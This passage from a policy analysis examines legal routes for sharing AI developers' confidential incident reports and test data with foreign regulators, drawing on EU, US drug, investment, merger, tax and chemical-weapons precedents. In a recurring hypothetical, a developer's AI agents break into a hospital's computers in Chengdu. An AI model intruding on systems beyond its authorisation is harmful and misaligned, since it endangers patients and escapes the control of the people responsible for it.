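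In *Secrecy Without Oversight*, the Maltese lawyer Ian Gauci criticises the Act for failing to distinguish publishing a secret from showing it to a regulator in confidence. Paragraph 5 makes roughly that distinction for foreign regulators, though Gauci does not discuss it. He also complains that companies can obstruct regulators by calling a document secret. To counter this, he cites a February 2025 ruling on a credit-scoring company, in which the EU's Court of Justice held that an authority or court must decide whether information deserves protection. By that reasoning, a developer could not block a transfer just by labelling the documents trade secrets.

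Article 78 does not define "adequate". The arrangement itself has to provide the guarantee, so a well-drafted promise might be enough. But EU judges have read the same word strictly in data-protection law. In 2015 and 2020 the Court of Justice struck down Commission decisions approving transfers of personal data to the United States, largely because American intelligence agencies could obtain the data whatever the receiving companies had promised. The court might be less strict about trade secrets, which raise fewer privacy questions. If it took the same approach, though, it would consider what the rest of the receiving state could do with a document, as well as what its AI regulator had promised.

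The United States would have a reasonable case that it can protect foreign information. The Trade Secrets Act makes leaks by federal employees a crime, and Exemption 4 of the Freedom of Information Act can cover information from foreign sources. In 1977 the Fifth Circuit let the US Export-Import Bank withhold financial information it had received from the Soviet Union's foreign trade bank. Congress still added a specific protection for medicines. Since 2012, Title 21 of the U.S. Code has expressly allowed the health secretary to withhold certain drug information that a foreign agency supplies in confidence, for a period the two governments agree or up to 36 months if they don't set one. CAISI has no such statute. It also may not count as a "regulatory authority", because it tests models by agreement and does not regulate companies, so the Commission might prefer to deal with the Commerce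 Department's export-control bureau.

In China, by contrast, the Cyberspace Administration is clearly a regulator, since companies must register chatbots with it before offering them to the public. The agency can promise that its own staff will keep a report secret, but it would struggle to guarantee that the security services or an industry ministry will never ask for it. The Commission might still accept the agency's promise for less sensitive facts, such as the date of an intrusion.

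It is unclear whether the Commission or any member state has concluded an arrangement under paragraph 5, and Article 78 doesn't require them to publish one. An official without an arrangement might turn to paragraph 4, which preserves authorities' existing rights and duties to circulate warnings, including in cross-border cooperation. That could help an official send China a bare warning. But paragraph 4 grants no new powers, and its drafters may have been thinking mainly of cooperation within the EU.

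A developer could probably fight a transfer more easily in Europe than in the United States. In a 1986 case involving the chemicals manufacturer Akzo, the Court of Justice held that the European Commission must hear a company, and give it time to go to court, before showing its business secrets to a competitor that had complained about it. A developer would argue that it deserves the same protection before its secrets go to a rival state. The Commission would reply that a regulator bound to secrecy is not a competitor, an argument that is stronger for a British regulator than for a Chinese one.

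### Foreign-investment review

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) examines foreign purchases of American businesses for risks to national security. The buyer and the target may have to describe their technology, customers and finances. CFIUS will not publicly confirm that a company has filed a notice unless the company has already disclosed it. It explains that it relies heavily on voluntary filings, and that promising secrecy encourages companies to file promptly.

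Title 50 of the U.S. Code, section 4565(c), bars anyone from making these filings public but lets the committee share them with a government body of a "United States ally or partner". Only the committee's chairperson can authorise this, and only as far as national security requires. The recipient must follow appropriate confidentiality and classification rules. The committee does not need the companies' consent. The statute encourages the chairperson to set up a formal process, including regular meetings, for exchanging information about particular technologies and the entities acquiring them, many of which are presumably Chinese.

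The Treasury Secretary chairs CFIUS by law, so Scott Bessent, who announced the AI dialogue with China, also decides which foreign governments may see its files. The section does not define "ally" or "partner", but a judge would be very unlikely to accept China as a partner, though a lawyer might argue that it has become one in AI safety. Congress added these words in 2018, in a law it passed largely out of concern about Chinese investment, and the section describes the exchange as a way to protect the security of both countries against risky investment.

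Congress also used the clause in 50 U.S.C. § 4588, which allows sharing with an "ally or partner", in this case at the direction of a cabinet secretary. Congress could easily copy it into an AI reporting law, and Obernolte and Trahan's June draft already uses similar words. CAISI could then send incident reports to the UK without asking the developer, but it could not send them to China on the same terms, whatever China promised.

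The foreign-investment law also lets the committee share information with a government that fails the ally-or-partner test if the parties have consented to disclose that information to third parties. FindLaw reproduces a regulation that repeats both the ally-or-partner exception and the consent exception. A company could in principle consent to disclosure to a Chinese ministry, although few companies in a national-security review would think that wise.

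### Drug regulation

Under section 379(c) of Title 21, the US health secretary may give trade secrets about drugs to a foreign government only after certifying that it has the "authority and demonstrated ability" to protect them. The secretary can delegate that decision only to the head of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The foreign government must promise in writing not to disclose the information unless the company gives written permission or the secretary declares a relevant public health emergency.

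Even a certified government receives trade secrets only in limited circumstances. The FDA may share information about a factory inspection if the foreign government could have obtained it anyway and will use it only for civil regulation. It may share other information as part of an investigation, or to alert the foreign government that it may need to investigate, but only if it has reasonable grounds to believe that a drug has a reasonable probability of causing death or serious harm. The FDA does not need the company's consent in any of these circumstances. An AI law modeled on these rules could allow an urgent alert about AI agents out of control in a hospital's computers, but not a monthly exchange of capability scores.

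The FDA may send certain trade secrets to Britain's medicines regulator, for example, because it has certified that agency. The conditions are less strict for confidential commercial information that is not a manufacturing secret. *Communications with foreign government officials*, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2015), requires a written statement of the foreign agency's legal power to protect the information and a written commitment not to disclose it. The FDA must also have the company's authorisation or decide that sharing would serve public health.

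The same regulation lets a visiting foreign scientist see even manufacturing secrets on the FDA's premises during a joint review or long-term training, if the work requires it. The FDA keeps physical control of the documents, and the scientist signs a secrecy commitment and confirms that they have no disqualifying financial interest in the industry. Gauci recommends similar secure facilities for European AI regulators. A Chinese scientist could likewise read an incident record in a CAISI office and leave without a copy. But the scientist would still remember the important parts, and a good idea for training agents may be only two sentences long.

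The FDA separates promises of secrecy from promises to cooperate. In *International Arrangements*, the FDA explains that a cooperative arrangement records two agencies' intention to work together but does not let the FDA share non-public information. To share that information, the FDA needs a confidentiality commitment, which permits sharing but does not require it. Judging by the public announcements, the AI dialogue with China so far resembles a cooperative arrangement.

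In February 2022 the FDA's list of *Confidentiality Commitments* included agencies in 42 countries, but not China. Several of the 42, such as Saudi Arabia, India and South Africa, are not treaty allies of the United States, so the FDA does not require an alliance.

The United States and China agreed in 2007 to warn each other about dangerous medicines. Their agreement, which the FDA publishes, is probably the closest precedent for an AI incident channel between the two countries. If either side determined that a shipment to the other had a reasonable probability of causing death or serious harm, it had to send written notice within 24 hours. The notice had to give reasons and, as they became available, details to help identify the shipment and its supplier. The United States also promised to share information from approval files and reports of adverse events for products China had chosen,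 including insulin and pacemakers.

The agreement has no confidentiality clause, and it leaves the FDA subject to existing American law. The FDA's regulation treats a message to a foreign official like a message to any member of the public, unless an exception applies. So without a confidentiality commitment from the Chinese agency, the FDA would have had to leave company secrets out of its warnings. Those warnings could still be useful, because a hospital can stop using a bad batch of insulin without knowing how the manufacturer made it. It is sometimes harder to warn about an AI incident without revealing a secret. The hospital in Chengdu may need to know which software flaw the agents used in order to keep them out, and the developer may regard the fact that its agents discovered that flaw as confidential.

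*Confidentiality Commitments; Responding to Unauthorized Disclosure of Non-Public Information* (2023), a guide for FDA staff, describes what happens when a foreign agency leaks information the FDA has shared with it. Passing the information to another branch of the same government counts as a leak unless that branch has made its own confidentiality commitment. The foreign agency promises to report a leak within a day of discovering it. The FDA can then stop sharing, ask for the return or destruction of every copy, and consider ending the commitment.

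The company gets less from this process. The foreign agency should normally tell it about the leak, but should avoid identifying the employee responsible or the person who received the information. An AI developer trying to prove that a competitor in Hangzhou has its method would need the recipient's name. It could ask the agency in the FDA's role under an AI agreement, but the FDA guide tells staff only to consult colleagues and lawyers when a company makes such a request. The guide also warns that companies may seek damages from the FDA and its staff for improper disclosures, and that employees may face prosecution under the Trade Secrets Act and other laws.

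### Consent in merger reviews

When two large companies merge, competition authorities in several countries may investigate the same deal. American confidentiality laws generally prevent the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Department of Justice from discussing a company's confidential information with foreign authorities unless the company consents. Companies often give this consent, which is called a waiver.

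The Federal Trade Commission and Department of Justice's *Model Waiver of Confidentiality* is a two-page letter in which a company allows an American agency to give a named foreign authority the information the company supplied, for use in a named investigation. The permission also covers the agency's own analysis where that reflects the company's secrets. The company keeps all its rights against disclosure to anyone else, but accepts that the foreign authority will protect the information under that authority's own laws.

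The Federal Trade Commission and Department of Justice (2015) explain in their guidance on the waiver letter that companies sign it because authorities that can compare evidence are more likely to finish their investigations at the same time and agree on remedies. A company may refuse without affecting the outcome, though the investigation may take longer. Staff at the authorities mostly cooperate by talking, and exchange documents less often. The agencies don't need a company's consent to share their own non-public information, such as whether they have opened an investigation. Sharing a statement that the US government had not ordered an intrusion wouldn't require consent either.

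Chinese authorities take part in this system. The Department of Justice and the FTC signed a memorandum with China's three antitrust agencies in 2011. Conventus Law (2015) describes a three-page framework between the European Commission and China's Ministry of Commerce, which then reviewed mergers. Each side promised to protect business secrets it received under a company's waiver. European and American officials had already reported effective cooperation with the ministry in earlier cases, including laboratory equipment maker Thermo Fisher's purchase of the biotechnology company Life Technologies. These arrangements show that Western regulators considered company consent and a Chinese promise a workable basis for sharing, even though the ministry also promoted Chinese trade. They do not prove that any particular secret reached Beijing.

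A merging company has a strong reason to consent because it usually needs China's approval to complete the deal and has already had to tell the ministry a great deal about its business. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in China and have no such approval to seek. A developer whose agents had broken into a Chinese hospital might still consent, to show that the intrusion was an accident and avoid sanctions or criminal charges against its staff. It would have much less reason to consent to sharing test scores.

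A developer could easily adapt the model waiver by naming one office in one ministry, one incident and the facts it agrees to release. It could require the American agency to obtain a written promise not to pass those facts on, and set a date after which no further disclosures are allowed. The waiver should also state that the developer still regards the information as secret from everyone else, in case a journalist or former employee later argues otherwise.

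A developer can waive only its own rights, and this limit on consent matters more for AI incidents than for mergers. The report on the Chengdu intrusion might include a cloud company's server logs, or details of a flaw in another company's software. The American agency would need consent from those companies too, or would have to remove their information, which would probably be quicker in an emergency.

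### Tax treaties

Tax authorities also exchange confidential company information, and they don't need the company's consent. Most tax treaties follow a model from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich democracies. Article 26 of the model (OECD, 2012) requires each country to supply information that is foreseeably relevant to the other's taxes. The recipient must keep the information as secret as its own tax records and may normally use it only for tax purposes. The OECD's *Update to the Commentary on Article 26* (2024) explains that countries can help each other only if each is assured that the other will keep the information confidential.

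Paragraph 3(c) of the article lets a country refuse to supply information that would disclose a trade, business, industrial, commercial or professional secret, or a trade process. The government decides whether to refuse, and a company cannot insist that it do so. In its commentary, the OECD also discourages governments from reading "secret" too broadly, since ordinary accounts and financial records seldom qualify.

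The United States has had a Senate-approved tax treaty with China since the 1980s. The treaty includes an article on exchanging information, and the US tax code lets officials disclose companies' tax records to a treaty partner within the treaty's terms. Chinese officials can therefore receive confidential information about American companies without the companies' consent. A request about an AI developer's Chinese subsidiary might reveal what the subsidiary paid its parent for software or computing. It would be unlikely to reveal how the parent trained a model, and the US government could refuse to share that information.

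This precedent shows that American law sometimes allows confidential business information to go to a rival state. It is much less helpful for the most sensitive AI information, because countries wrote the trade-secret exception to keep that kind of information out of the exchange. An AI treaty with the same exception would let both the United States and China send routine facts and withhold methods.

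### What world trade law requires

Article 39 of the TRIPS agreement covers data that companies submit to governments, but the specific duty in paragraph 3 is narrower than the ban on sharing company data that is sometimes attributed to the agreement. It applies when a government requires undisclosed test data before approving a medicine or farm chemical that uses a new chemical entity, and producing the data took considerable effort. The government must then protect the data against unfair commercial use. It must also protect the data against disclosure, unless disclosure is necessary to protect the public or the government takes steps to prevent unfair commercial use.

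An AI model is neither a medicine nor a farm chemical, so paragraph 3 does not apply to its test results. Even for medicines, a government could argue that a confidential transfer with proper safeguards falls within the second exception. An AI developer would have to rely on paragraph 2 instead, which requires countries to let the owners of secrets stop others from disclosing or using them "in a manner contrary to honest commercial practices". That phrase fits a competitor who bribes an employee fairly well, but it is a stretch to apply it to an official who warns another government about an accident. It could still apply to a Chinese company that later used what the official had sent.

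TRIPS also has a security exception that lets a country take action it considers necessary for its essential security interests during an emergency in international relations. The US government might invoke it for an urgent warning, if it needed to. Only governments can bring cases at the World Trade Organization, so if the United States had sent a developer's secret, the developer would need another government to complain on its behalf.

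China made a more specific promise to the United States in the Phase One trade agreement of January 2020. It agreed to prohibit its officials from disclosing trade secrets and confidential business information without authorisation, and to penalise those who did. The promise covers information that companies submit in Chinese legal and regulatory proceedings, so it would probably not cover a report that Beijing received from the US government. Negotiators could extend the wording to cover an incident channel.

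### Which conditions could a rival state meet?

The sharing provisions differ most in what they require of the recipient and in what the company can do about it.

| Provision | Recipient | Purpose | Confidentiality test | Company consent | Remedy for a leak or misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 78(5) | Regulator outside the EU | Any necessary exchange | Arrangement that guarantees adequate confidentiality | Not required | Action in the EU courts against an unlawful transfer |
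| US foreign-investment review | Government body of an ally or partner | National security | Appropriate confidentiality and classification rules | Not required, but allows wider sharing | Criminal penalties for US officials |
| US drug law (trade secrets) | Certified foreign government | Inspections, investigations and safety alerts | Legal authority and demonstrated ability to protect secrets | Not required for the transfer; normally required for further disclosure | End of sharing; possible damages claim against the FDA |
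| US merger review | Authority named in the waiver | One investigation | Recipient's own law | Required | Refusal of future waivers; any claim under the recipient's law |
| OECD model tax treaty | Treaty partner's tax authority | Tax | Same secrecy as domestic tax records | Not required, but the government may withhold trade secrets | End of exchange |

China fails the ally-or-partner test whatever it promises, because the test depends on the whole relationship between two countries. Even a Chinese agency with a perfect record of keeping secrets would fail it.

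China could quite easily meet the requirements on paper by naming a regulator, limiting the use of a report to safety and promising in writing not to pass it on. Its commerce ministry accepted similar terms for mergers. Confining a report to the agency that signed would be harder. The FDA's rule that every other branch of government counts as an outsider would help, but American officials might never learn that someone had broken it.

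China could in principle meet the "demonstrated ability" condition, but probably could not today. After the American accusations about copied models, an official would find it hard to certify China as a safe recipient. China also cannot build a record of protecting American AI secrets until it receives some. The two governments could start with facts that would do little damage if they leaked, such as the date of an incident, and then watch for signs that the information had reached Chinese companies. But this would be a weak test, because a ministry might protect a hundred such notices and still pass on the first one that contained a valuable training method.

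Company consent avoids the problem of certifying China, because the developer decides whether to trust the recipient. It is the only one of these conditions that would work for a rival state without a new statute or treaty, provided that export controls and classification rules allow the transfer. The weak point of all five provisions is that they rely on the sender's ability to stop sharing after a leak. That threat deters a foreign government only if it values future reports more than what it could gain by misusing those it already has. Tax and merger authorities need each other's help every year, but an incident channel might go months without a message, so the Chinese government would have less to lose by misusing a report.

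## How did arms-control treaties carry company secrets to rival states?

The Chemical Weapons Convention is the closest precedent for sending an AI developer's secrets to a rival state. It bans chemical weapons, but factories use many of the same chemicals in ordinary products, so private companies have to report on their work and admit foreign inspectors. American plants' reports go to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), an international body in The Hague, and the other member countries can see much of what they contain. The OPCW (2025) counted 193 members in 2024, including China, Russia and Iran.

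Brock (*Experience of U.S. Industry With Chemical Weapons Convention Inspections*, 2000) gives the example of thiodiglycol, which is used in ballpoint-pen ink but can also be used to make mustard gas. A company that handles such chemicals above certain amounts must report each year how much it has and where. A competitor could use those figures to estimate the plant's output or guess at its recipe. By 2006 the rules applied to more than 640 American plant sites, and inspectors could visit 97% of them, according to *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2006), a review by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs the system.

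Americans argued about the risk to trade secrets before the United States joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997. In 1993 the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised Congress, concluded that the trade-off between checking compliance and protecting secrets was unavoidable, but that companies could reduce the danger by preparing. At a 1997 Senate hearing, reproduced in the Federation of American Scientists' *Chemical Weapons Convention*, an opponent warned that small and medium-sized businesses would suffer most from the inspections, legal fees and possible loss of proprietary information. The main chemical trade association supported the treaty anyway. American companies had helped to write the inspection rules, and they would have lost business if the United States had stayed out, because the treaty restricts trade in some chemicals with non-members.

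### How US law authorises the transfer

Congress implemented the treaty through the *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998*. Its confidentiality rules, now at 22 U.S.C. § 6744, begin by exempting from FOIA confidential business information that the government obtains under the treaty. The Act's definition of that information lists several kinds, including chemical structures, operating methods and the quantities a plant uses. An AI statute could similarly list the number of copies of a model that took part in an incident. Agencies would then have less need to argue about whether information about a testing accident is commercial.

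The section then orders officials to give the information to the OPCW's staff or to other member countries, as the treaty requires. The government lacked this kind of authority in *Chrysler*. An official who passes on a plant's report under the treaty commits no offence under the Trade Secrets Act, even if the company objects and the recipient works for the Chinese government. A Commerce Department regulation (reproduced by CustomsMobile) also gives companies notice that the government will share their confidential information with the OPCW or other members. A company that files a report therefore can't claim later that it expected the information to stay within the US government.

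Officials must also disclose information to anyone else if the State Department, which administers the treaty in the United States, determines that doing so is in the national interest. They must normally give the company 30 days' notice and a hearing, and tell it at least ten days before the release whether its objections succeeded. They can skip the notice if it would conflict with national security or law enforcement. AI developers have no similar right to notice and a hearing.

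An official who knowingly and wilfully gives protected information to an unauthorised person, in the United States or abroad, faces up to five years in prison, compared with one year under the Trade Secrets Act. The offence also covers OPCW employees. But Congress drafted it badly, because it applies to disclosures that the section's first paragraph prohibits, and read literally, that paragraph prohibits only releases under FOIA. A defendant could therefore argue that a private leak is not a crime under the section, although the mention of recipients abroad suggests that Congress meant it to be.

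### Who pays for a leak?

Under section 6713 of the U.S. Code, a company can claim compensation from the United States if an OPCW employee's actions amount to a taking of the company's property. The government therefore can't avoid liability by blaming the foreign inspector. If a Chinese ministry leaked an AI incident report today, the U.S. government would defend itself in roughly that way.

The company must first produce enough evidence to make it plausible that an OPCW official or inspector took or disclosed its proprietary information without authorisation. The government then has to disprove the claim. The court must consider, among other things, whether the technology emerged elsewhere within a reasonable time after the inspection when it weighs the company's evidence. This helps a company that has no witness to the leak but can point to a competitor's similar product.

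An AI developer would benefit a good deal from such a rule. In the earlier example of a 20% chance of losing $400 million, the developer could prove only one leak in four, so its claim was worth $20 million. If a lighter burden of proof allowed it to win in half of the cases, the claim would be worth twice as much:

0.20 × 0.50 × $400 million = $40 million

The company must give the State Department a year's notice before it files a takings claim. During that year, the department has to seek redress by diplomatic and other means, and the time limit for suing is paused.

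Companies may also sue in the ordinary federal courts for torts by OPCW inspectors or American officials, and the United States may not raise sovereign immunity. That appears to remove the two exceptions that would obstruct an AI developer's tort claim, one for policy decisions and the other for injuries abroad.

To recover the money, Congress also let the Attorney General sue a foreign country that refuses to reimburse the United States for a leak by an inspector who acted at that country's direction. An inspector whose leak has made the United States liable faces sanctions for at least ten years, as does any foreign company that knowingly encouraged the leak. They lose access to American weapons, controlled technology and bank credit, and the President must block their assets to recover the money. People who trade in stolen business information can't get visas, and neither can their spouses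 or young children.

If the President finds persuasive information that a foreign government knowingly encouraged a leak, that country faces sanctions for at least five years, unless the President waives them for national security. Some sanctions would have no effect on China because the United States already refuses to sell it arms, but others would harm it, especially the ban on landings by government-owned airlines, since the Chinese state controls the country's largest carriers.

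The lighter burden of proof in these provisions applies only to leaks by OPCW officials and inspectors. It would not cover a civil servant in Beijing who passed an American plant's report to a Chinese manufacturer. The American company could still argue that sending the report had been a taking, but it would have to prove its case in the usual way. The AI incident channel runs directly between two governments, so a law copied from the 1998 Act would not cover leaks by the receiving ministry, which developers have most reason to fear. Congress could close this gap by making the United States liable for those leaks as well.

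Section 6712 of the U.S. Code forbids the government to require anyone, as a condition of a federal contract or benefit, to waive a constitutional right for any purpose related to the treaty. The government can't, for example, make a chemical company bidding for an army contract give up its right to compensation. An AI statute with the same clause would settle the dispute over licence conditions in the developers' favour, at some cost to the taxpayer.

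### The OPCW's confidentiality rules

The treaty has its own secrecy rules in the OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*. The US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention* explains that the annex has the same legal force as the main articles. Under the annex, the OPCW may require only the minimum information it needs. Its staff may see confidential information only if their work demands it, and they sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave. A government gets at least 30 days' notice before an employee is cleared to see confidential information about its territory, so it has time to raise concerns.

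The annex also tries to limit the spread of sensitive material. Inspectors may not record things they notice by chance that are unrelated to compliance. Plans and photographs that they need only for one plant can be locked up there. The OPCW must, as far as possible, store information in a form that does not directly identify the plant. If necessary, it must also rewrite an inspection report in less sensitive terms before sending it to other countries.

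The OPCW routinely gives the annual reports and declarations to all members so that each can check that the others are complying. The treaty's inspection rules determine which details of a plant they receive. Each member must protect the information according to its classification and explain its precautions if asked. Under the annex, governments and the OPCW's head decide which information is confidential, so a company that wants a document protected has to persuade its own government.

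The OPCW takes this secrecy seriously. At the country's request, its public reports still refer to one of the eight countries that declared chemical weapons only as "a State Party". But outsiders worked out long ago that it is almost certainly South Korea, since so few countries fit the description.

The rules are weaker after a breach. The head of the OPCW must investigate, can discipline staff and can waive their legal immunity in serious cases, but the organisation is not liable. Disputes involving both a country and the OPCW go to a special commission, where an injured company has no standing and must rely on its government. This is probably partly why the American statute is unusually generous to companies.

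### Managed access

Managed access lets inspectors into a plant while shielding whatever they don't need to see. In routine inspections of American companies, inspectors mainly need to confirm that a plant's reports are accurate and that the plant isn't making undeclared weapons chemicals. They can do much of this by comparing what goes into the plant with what comes out, without learning how the process works.

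Brock, an official at Congress's audit office, described how the first seven companies that received inspectors prepared. One moved barrels of unrelated chemicals into a storeroom the inspectors would not enter, because identifying the chemicals could have revealed its business. Another covered labels on pipes. A third made sure every screen in its control room showed something harmless before the inspectors walked in. Some companies wrote summary sheets because the raw production data would have revealed too much.

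American law gives companies further protection. An owner may refuse entry for any reason or none, and the government must then get a warrant. Unless the treaty requires it, inspectors may not examine research, pricing, sales or personnel data. An FBI agent accompanies every inspection. The President can reject an inspector who would endanger the country's security or "economic well-being", and no court can review that decision. By 2000 the United States had blocked Cuban and Iranian nationals from inspecting its plants.

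Samples are harder to manage because a chemist who has one can analyse it for anything. The 1998 Act therefore forbids inspectors to send samples taken in the United States to a laboratory abroad. American officials also planned to use what the Bureau of Industry and Security calls "blinding" software, which limits the analysis to avoid revealing unrelated business information. As of February 2006, they had not had to test this in a real industrial inspection. Inspectors had taken samples at industrial sites only twice worldwide, both times at the inspected country's request.

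### How often have secrets leaked?

All seven companies told Brock's team that they had protected their proprietary information. Roger Majak, the Commerce Department official responsible for the inspections, testified the same day that his department had hosted ten inspections and had never had to force a company to disclose anything. Susan Koch, a Defense Department official, knew of no disclosure of sensitive information from 270 inspections, visits and monitoring shifts at military sites. Their testimony is in the House Committee on Government Reform's *The Biological Weapon Convention* (2001), the record of a September 2000 hearing.

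By February 2006 the Commerce Department had hosted 67 industrial inspections and sent the OPCW about 7,400 declarations and amendments. The department and the inspectors had disagreed about access during the first 18 months but had since resolved this. The average inspection cost a company about $24,000, less than half what the department had predicted.

The commission for confidentiality disputes seems to have had little to do. In her *Opening Statement to the Twenty-Sixth Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission*, Melono (2024) told members that they would practise on a mock case that year, and she mentioned real disputes only as a possibility. There is also no well-known court ruling on a claim for compensation under section 6713, which Congress passed 28 years ago.

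This is a good record, but it is much better evidence about inspectors than about governments. A company can watch an inspector all day, but it can't know who reads its declaration in Beijing or Moscow. If a competitor used information from the declaration, the company's managers might attribute the competitor's progress to good research. The record also doesn't include challenge inspections, the most intrusive kind, which one member can demand if it suspects another of cheating. No member requested one in 2024, and apparently none ever has.

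Members may also try to steal information that the rules bar them from seeing. In April 2018 Dutch authorities caught four Russian military intelligence officers beside the OPCW's headquarters, with equipment for breaking into its wireless network in the boot of their car. They were probably more interested in the OPCW's investigations of poisonings than in factory data, but Russia was a member and had the same duties of confidentiality as the others.

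### How the nuclear inspectorate differs

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. An agreement called the Additional Protocol gives it more information and wider access to sites. The American version, in force since 2009, requires the IAEA to protect commercial, technological and industrial secrets, and allows limits on inspectors' access ("managed access") to protect commercially sensitive information.

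The US law that implements the protocol has simpler confidentiality rules than the chemical statute. It exempts from FOIA everything the government receives under the protocol, so agencies don't have to decide whether each record is confidential business information. Congress did not add special rules on compensation or sanctions for leaks.

It may have seen less need for them because the IAEA doesn't routinely circulate one country's declarations to the others. Its staff study the information and report their conclusions. They may give specific information to the IAEA's governing board, which normally includes China, if the board needs it. A Chinese official should therefore learn much less about an American company from the nuclear system than from the chemical one. This makes the IAEA the better model for sharing AI information that is valuable to a competitor, if the two governments could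 agree on a body they both trusted.

### The failed protocol on biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspection system. In 1995 its members began negotiating a protocol that would add one, borrowing heavily from the chemical treaty. Dando points out in *The Strengthened BTWC Protocol* that their mandate required them to protect sensitive commercial information. The talks collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft, partly to protect company secrets.

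The drug industry accepted some inspections. Scientists from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) and the industry association PhRMA set out their positions in a joint paper in August 2000, *Implementing the Biological Weapons Convention Protocol in the United States*, by Klotz, Chevrier and colleagues. Both groups supported annual declarations, investigations where there was evidence of a violation, and managed access on every visit. They disagreed about visits made without an accusation, to clarify a declaration or check it for openness. FAS considered these visits essential, but the industry thought they would do too little good to justify the risk to companies' secrets and reputations.

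*U.S. Government Concerns With A Compliance Protocol* (Brown, 2021) quotes a statement by three industry leaders, who regarded the clarification visits as accusatory inspections under another name, with significant risks for a company's research. Seachrist reported a related fear in the trade publication BioWorld, that a knowledgeable inspector might simply see something valuable.

Majak explained in his testimony why biology seemed harder to inspect than chemistry. Much information about chemical production was already public, and a plant's secrets often lay in one catalyst or technique that it could easily hide. A biotechnology company's most valuable secret might be in the genes of a living organism. Comparing inputs with outputs doesn't work when the product reproduces itself. An inspector with a sample could grow as much of it as he liked, so Majak considered sampling "out of the question".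 He still thought a worthwhile protocol was possible.

Both sides could cite trial inspections. The Defense Department tried out a visit to an American vaccine facility in 1995, and Koch said it underlined how difficult inspections of advanced biology would be. Brown describes another American trial at a government-owned site, where the staff had to give visitors access while protecting confidential business information. This managed access largely protected the secrets, and the visitors picked up only a limited amount of proprietary information. But it also took away much of the reassurance that the visit was supposed to provide. The visitors grew more suspicious of the areas they could not enter, even though the staff had offered alternatives, and they found it almost impossible to establish that nobody was working on weapons there.

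On 25 July 2001 the chief American negotiator rejected the draft Biological Weapons Protocol. In *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), he explained that a company's overall capacity could reveal the size of its market, and the layout of its equipment could reveal what made it efficient. He said a company would have to hide so much that it would look guilty, and competitors could exploit the suspicion. Even then, inspectors might infer its secrets from what they saw. That week, one delegation had asked to delete the text's protection for proprietary information, on the grounds that it concerned only a few advanced countries.

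The United States had other objections besides secrecy. Donald Mahley argued that the inspections would not catch violators, because the United States alone had thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, of relevant facilities, and almost any of them could switch to weapons work. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) records that an American review had found 37 serious problems with the draft.

Whitehair and Brugger report in *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection* that no other country at the final talks opposed the protocol. Other governments thought the text was flawed but struck a reasonable balance between intrusiveness and secrecy. Pearson, Dando and Sims (2001), in *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol*, called the US rejection a huge mistake based on illogical assessments. At a House hearing earlier that month on *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2001),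 the former American disarmament ambassador James Leonard had argued that completing the protocol would improve American security despite its imperfections.

The supporters had a strong argument on trade secrets, because the draft's rules for managed access were nearly identical to those that had worked in chemical plants. The trial visits suggest that the rules would have protected most secrets in biology too. But the same trials also support Mahley's doubt that the visits would have detected a weapons programme.

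### Which lessons apply to AI?

Congress could reuse most of the chemical statute for AI, but even a good statute can't make the information easier to protect. An AI developer resembles a biotechnology company more than a chemical plant in how hard its information is to protect.

Model weights are the clearest case. A competitor who learned a chemical plant's recipe would still need to build a factory, but a copy of the weights is the finished product. As with Majak's organism, whoever has it can make more at almost no cost, so sanctions imposed a year later would punish the theft without undoing it. The rule that samples must stay in the country suggests a partial answer. Foreign experts could propose tests, American staff could run them on computers in the United States, and only the results would leave.

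The results of an inspection may also be secrets. Mahley's worry about plant capacity applies almost unchanged to a training-compute figure. A company can cover a pipe during an inspection, but it has no easy way to protect a number that both a foreign government and the company's competitors want.

The source of the information is also much harder to disguise for AI developers than for chemical plants. When the OPCW removes a name from a report, the report could describe any of hundreds of plants. CAISI has agreements with only a handful of developers, so an expert in Beijing could probably guess which one a notice described, much as outsiders identified South Korea.

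Mahley doubted that anyone could list all the places capable of biological weapons work. Only a few companies train the most advanced AI models, and they need very large data centres to do it, so a treaty that limited such training would have a better chance of finding the relevant sites than the biological protocol had. Inspectors would still face the problem from the trial visits, since a developer that hid its methods could leave them suspicious of what it had hidden.

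The incident channel is easier because there is no ban to verify. In a notice about the Chengdu hospital, the government needs to tell Chinese officials that the intrusion was an accident and that it is over. It doesn't have to prove that the developer has nothing else to hide, so it can withhold far more than an inspected factory could. The dispute over the biological protocol is therefore a much more serious warning for a future treaty limiting AI than for the exchange of notices that Washington and Beijing have announced.

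Developers would still want something in return for supporting a law that sent their information abroad. Chemical companies had export markets to protect, but drug companies saw mostly risk. The American AI companies that don't sell their models in China are in much the same position as the drug companies. A proposal in the joint paper by Klotz and colleagues might win developers over. Under it, a company would approve any national declaration about its own facility before the government submitted it, with a procedure for settling disagreements agreed in advance. A developer and CAISI could likewise approve a standard incident notice before any incident occurred.

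## Would Chinese law let Beijing share in return?

China's central government could lawfully send company information to Washington if it chose to, but Chinese law leaves hardly anyone else free to do so. An American developer can often make sharing lawful by consenting to it. A Chinese developer needs official approval to send many of its own records to foreign authorities, and it has little chance of stopping its government from sending them. The best evidence of how this works in practice is a dispute over the audit records of Chinese companies listed in New York. China kept American inspectors from those records for more than a decade, then signed an agreement in August 2022 and let the inspectors start work the following month.

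### What Chinese regulators know about AI developers

The Cyberspace Administration holds most of the relevant records. Since 2022, companies have had to file details of algorithms that could sway public opinion, including the type of algorithm and an assessment of its risks. Measures that took effect in August 2023 extended this to generative AI services, whose developers must also pass a security assessment. Article 19 of the measures lets inspectors require a company to explain the source, scale and type of its training data and how its algorithms work, according to the English text in CYRILLA, a database of internet law. xAI went to court to keep some of the same kinds of information out of a public summary in California.

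The agency may know much less about unreleased models. The 2023 measures do not apply to a model that a company develops without offering it to the public in mainland China. The assessments also concentrate on forbidden content, especially political content, and are not designed to find out whether a model can break into a computer network, which CAISI tests for.

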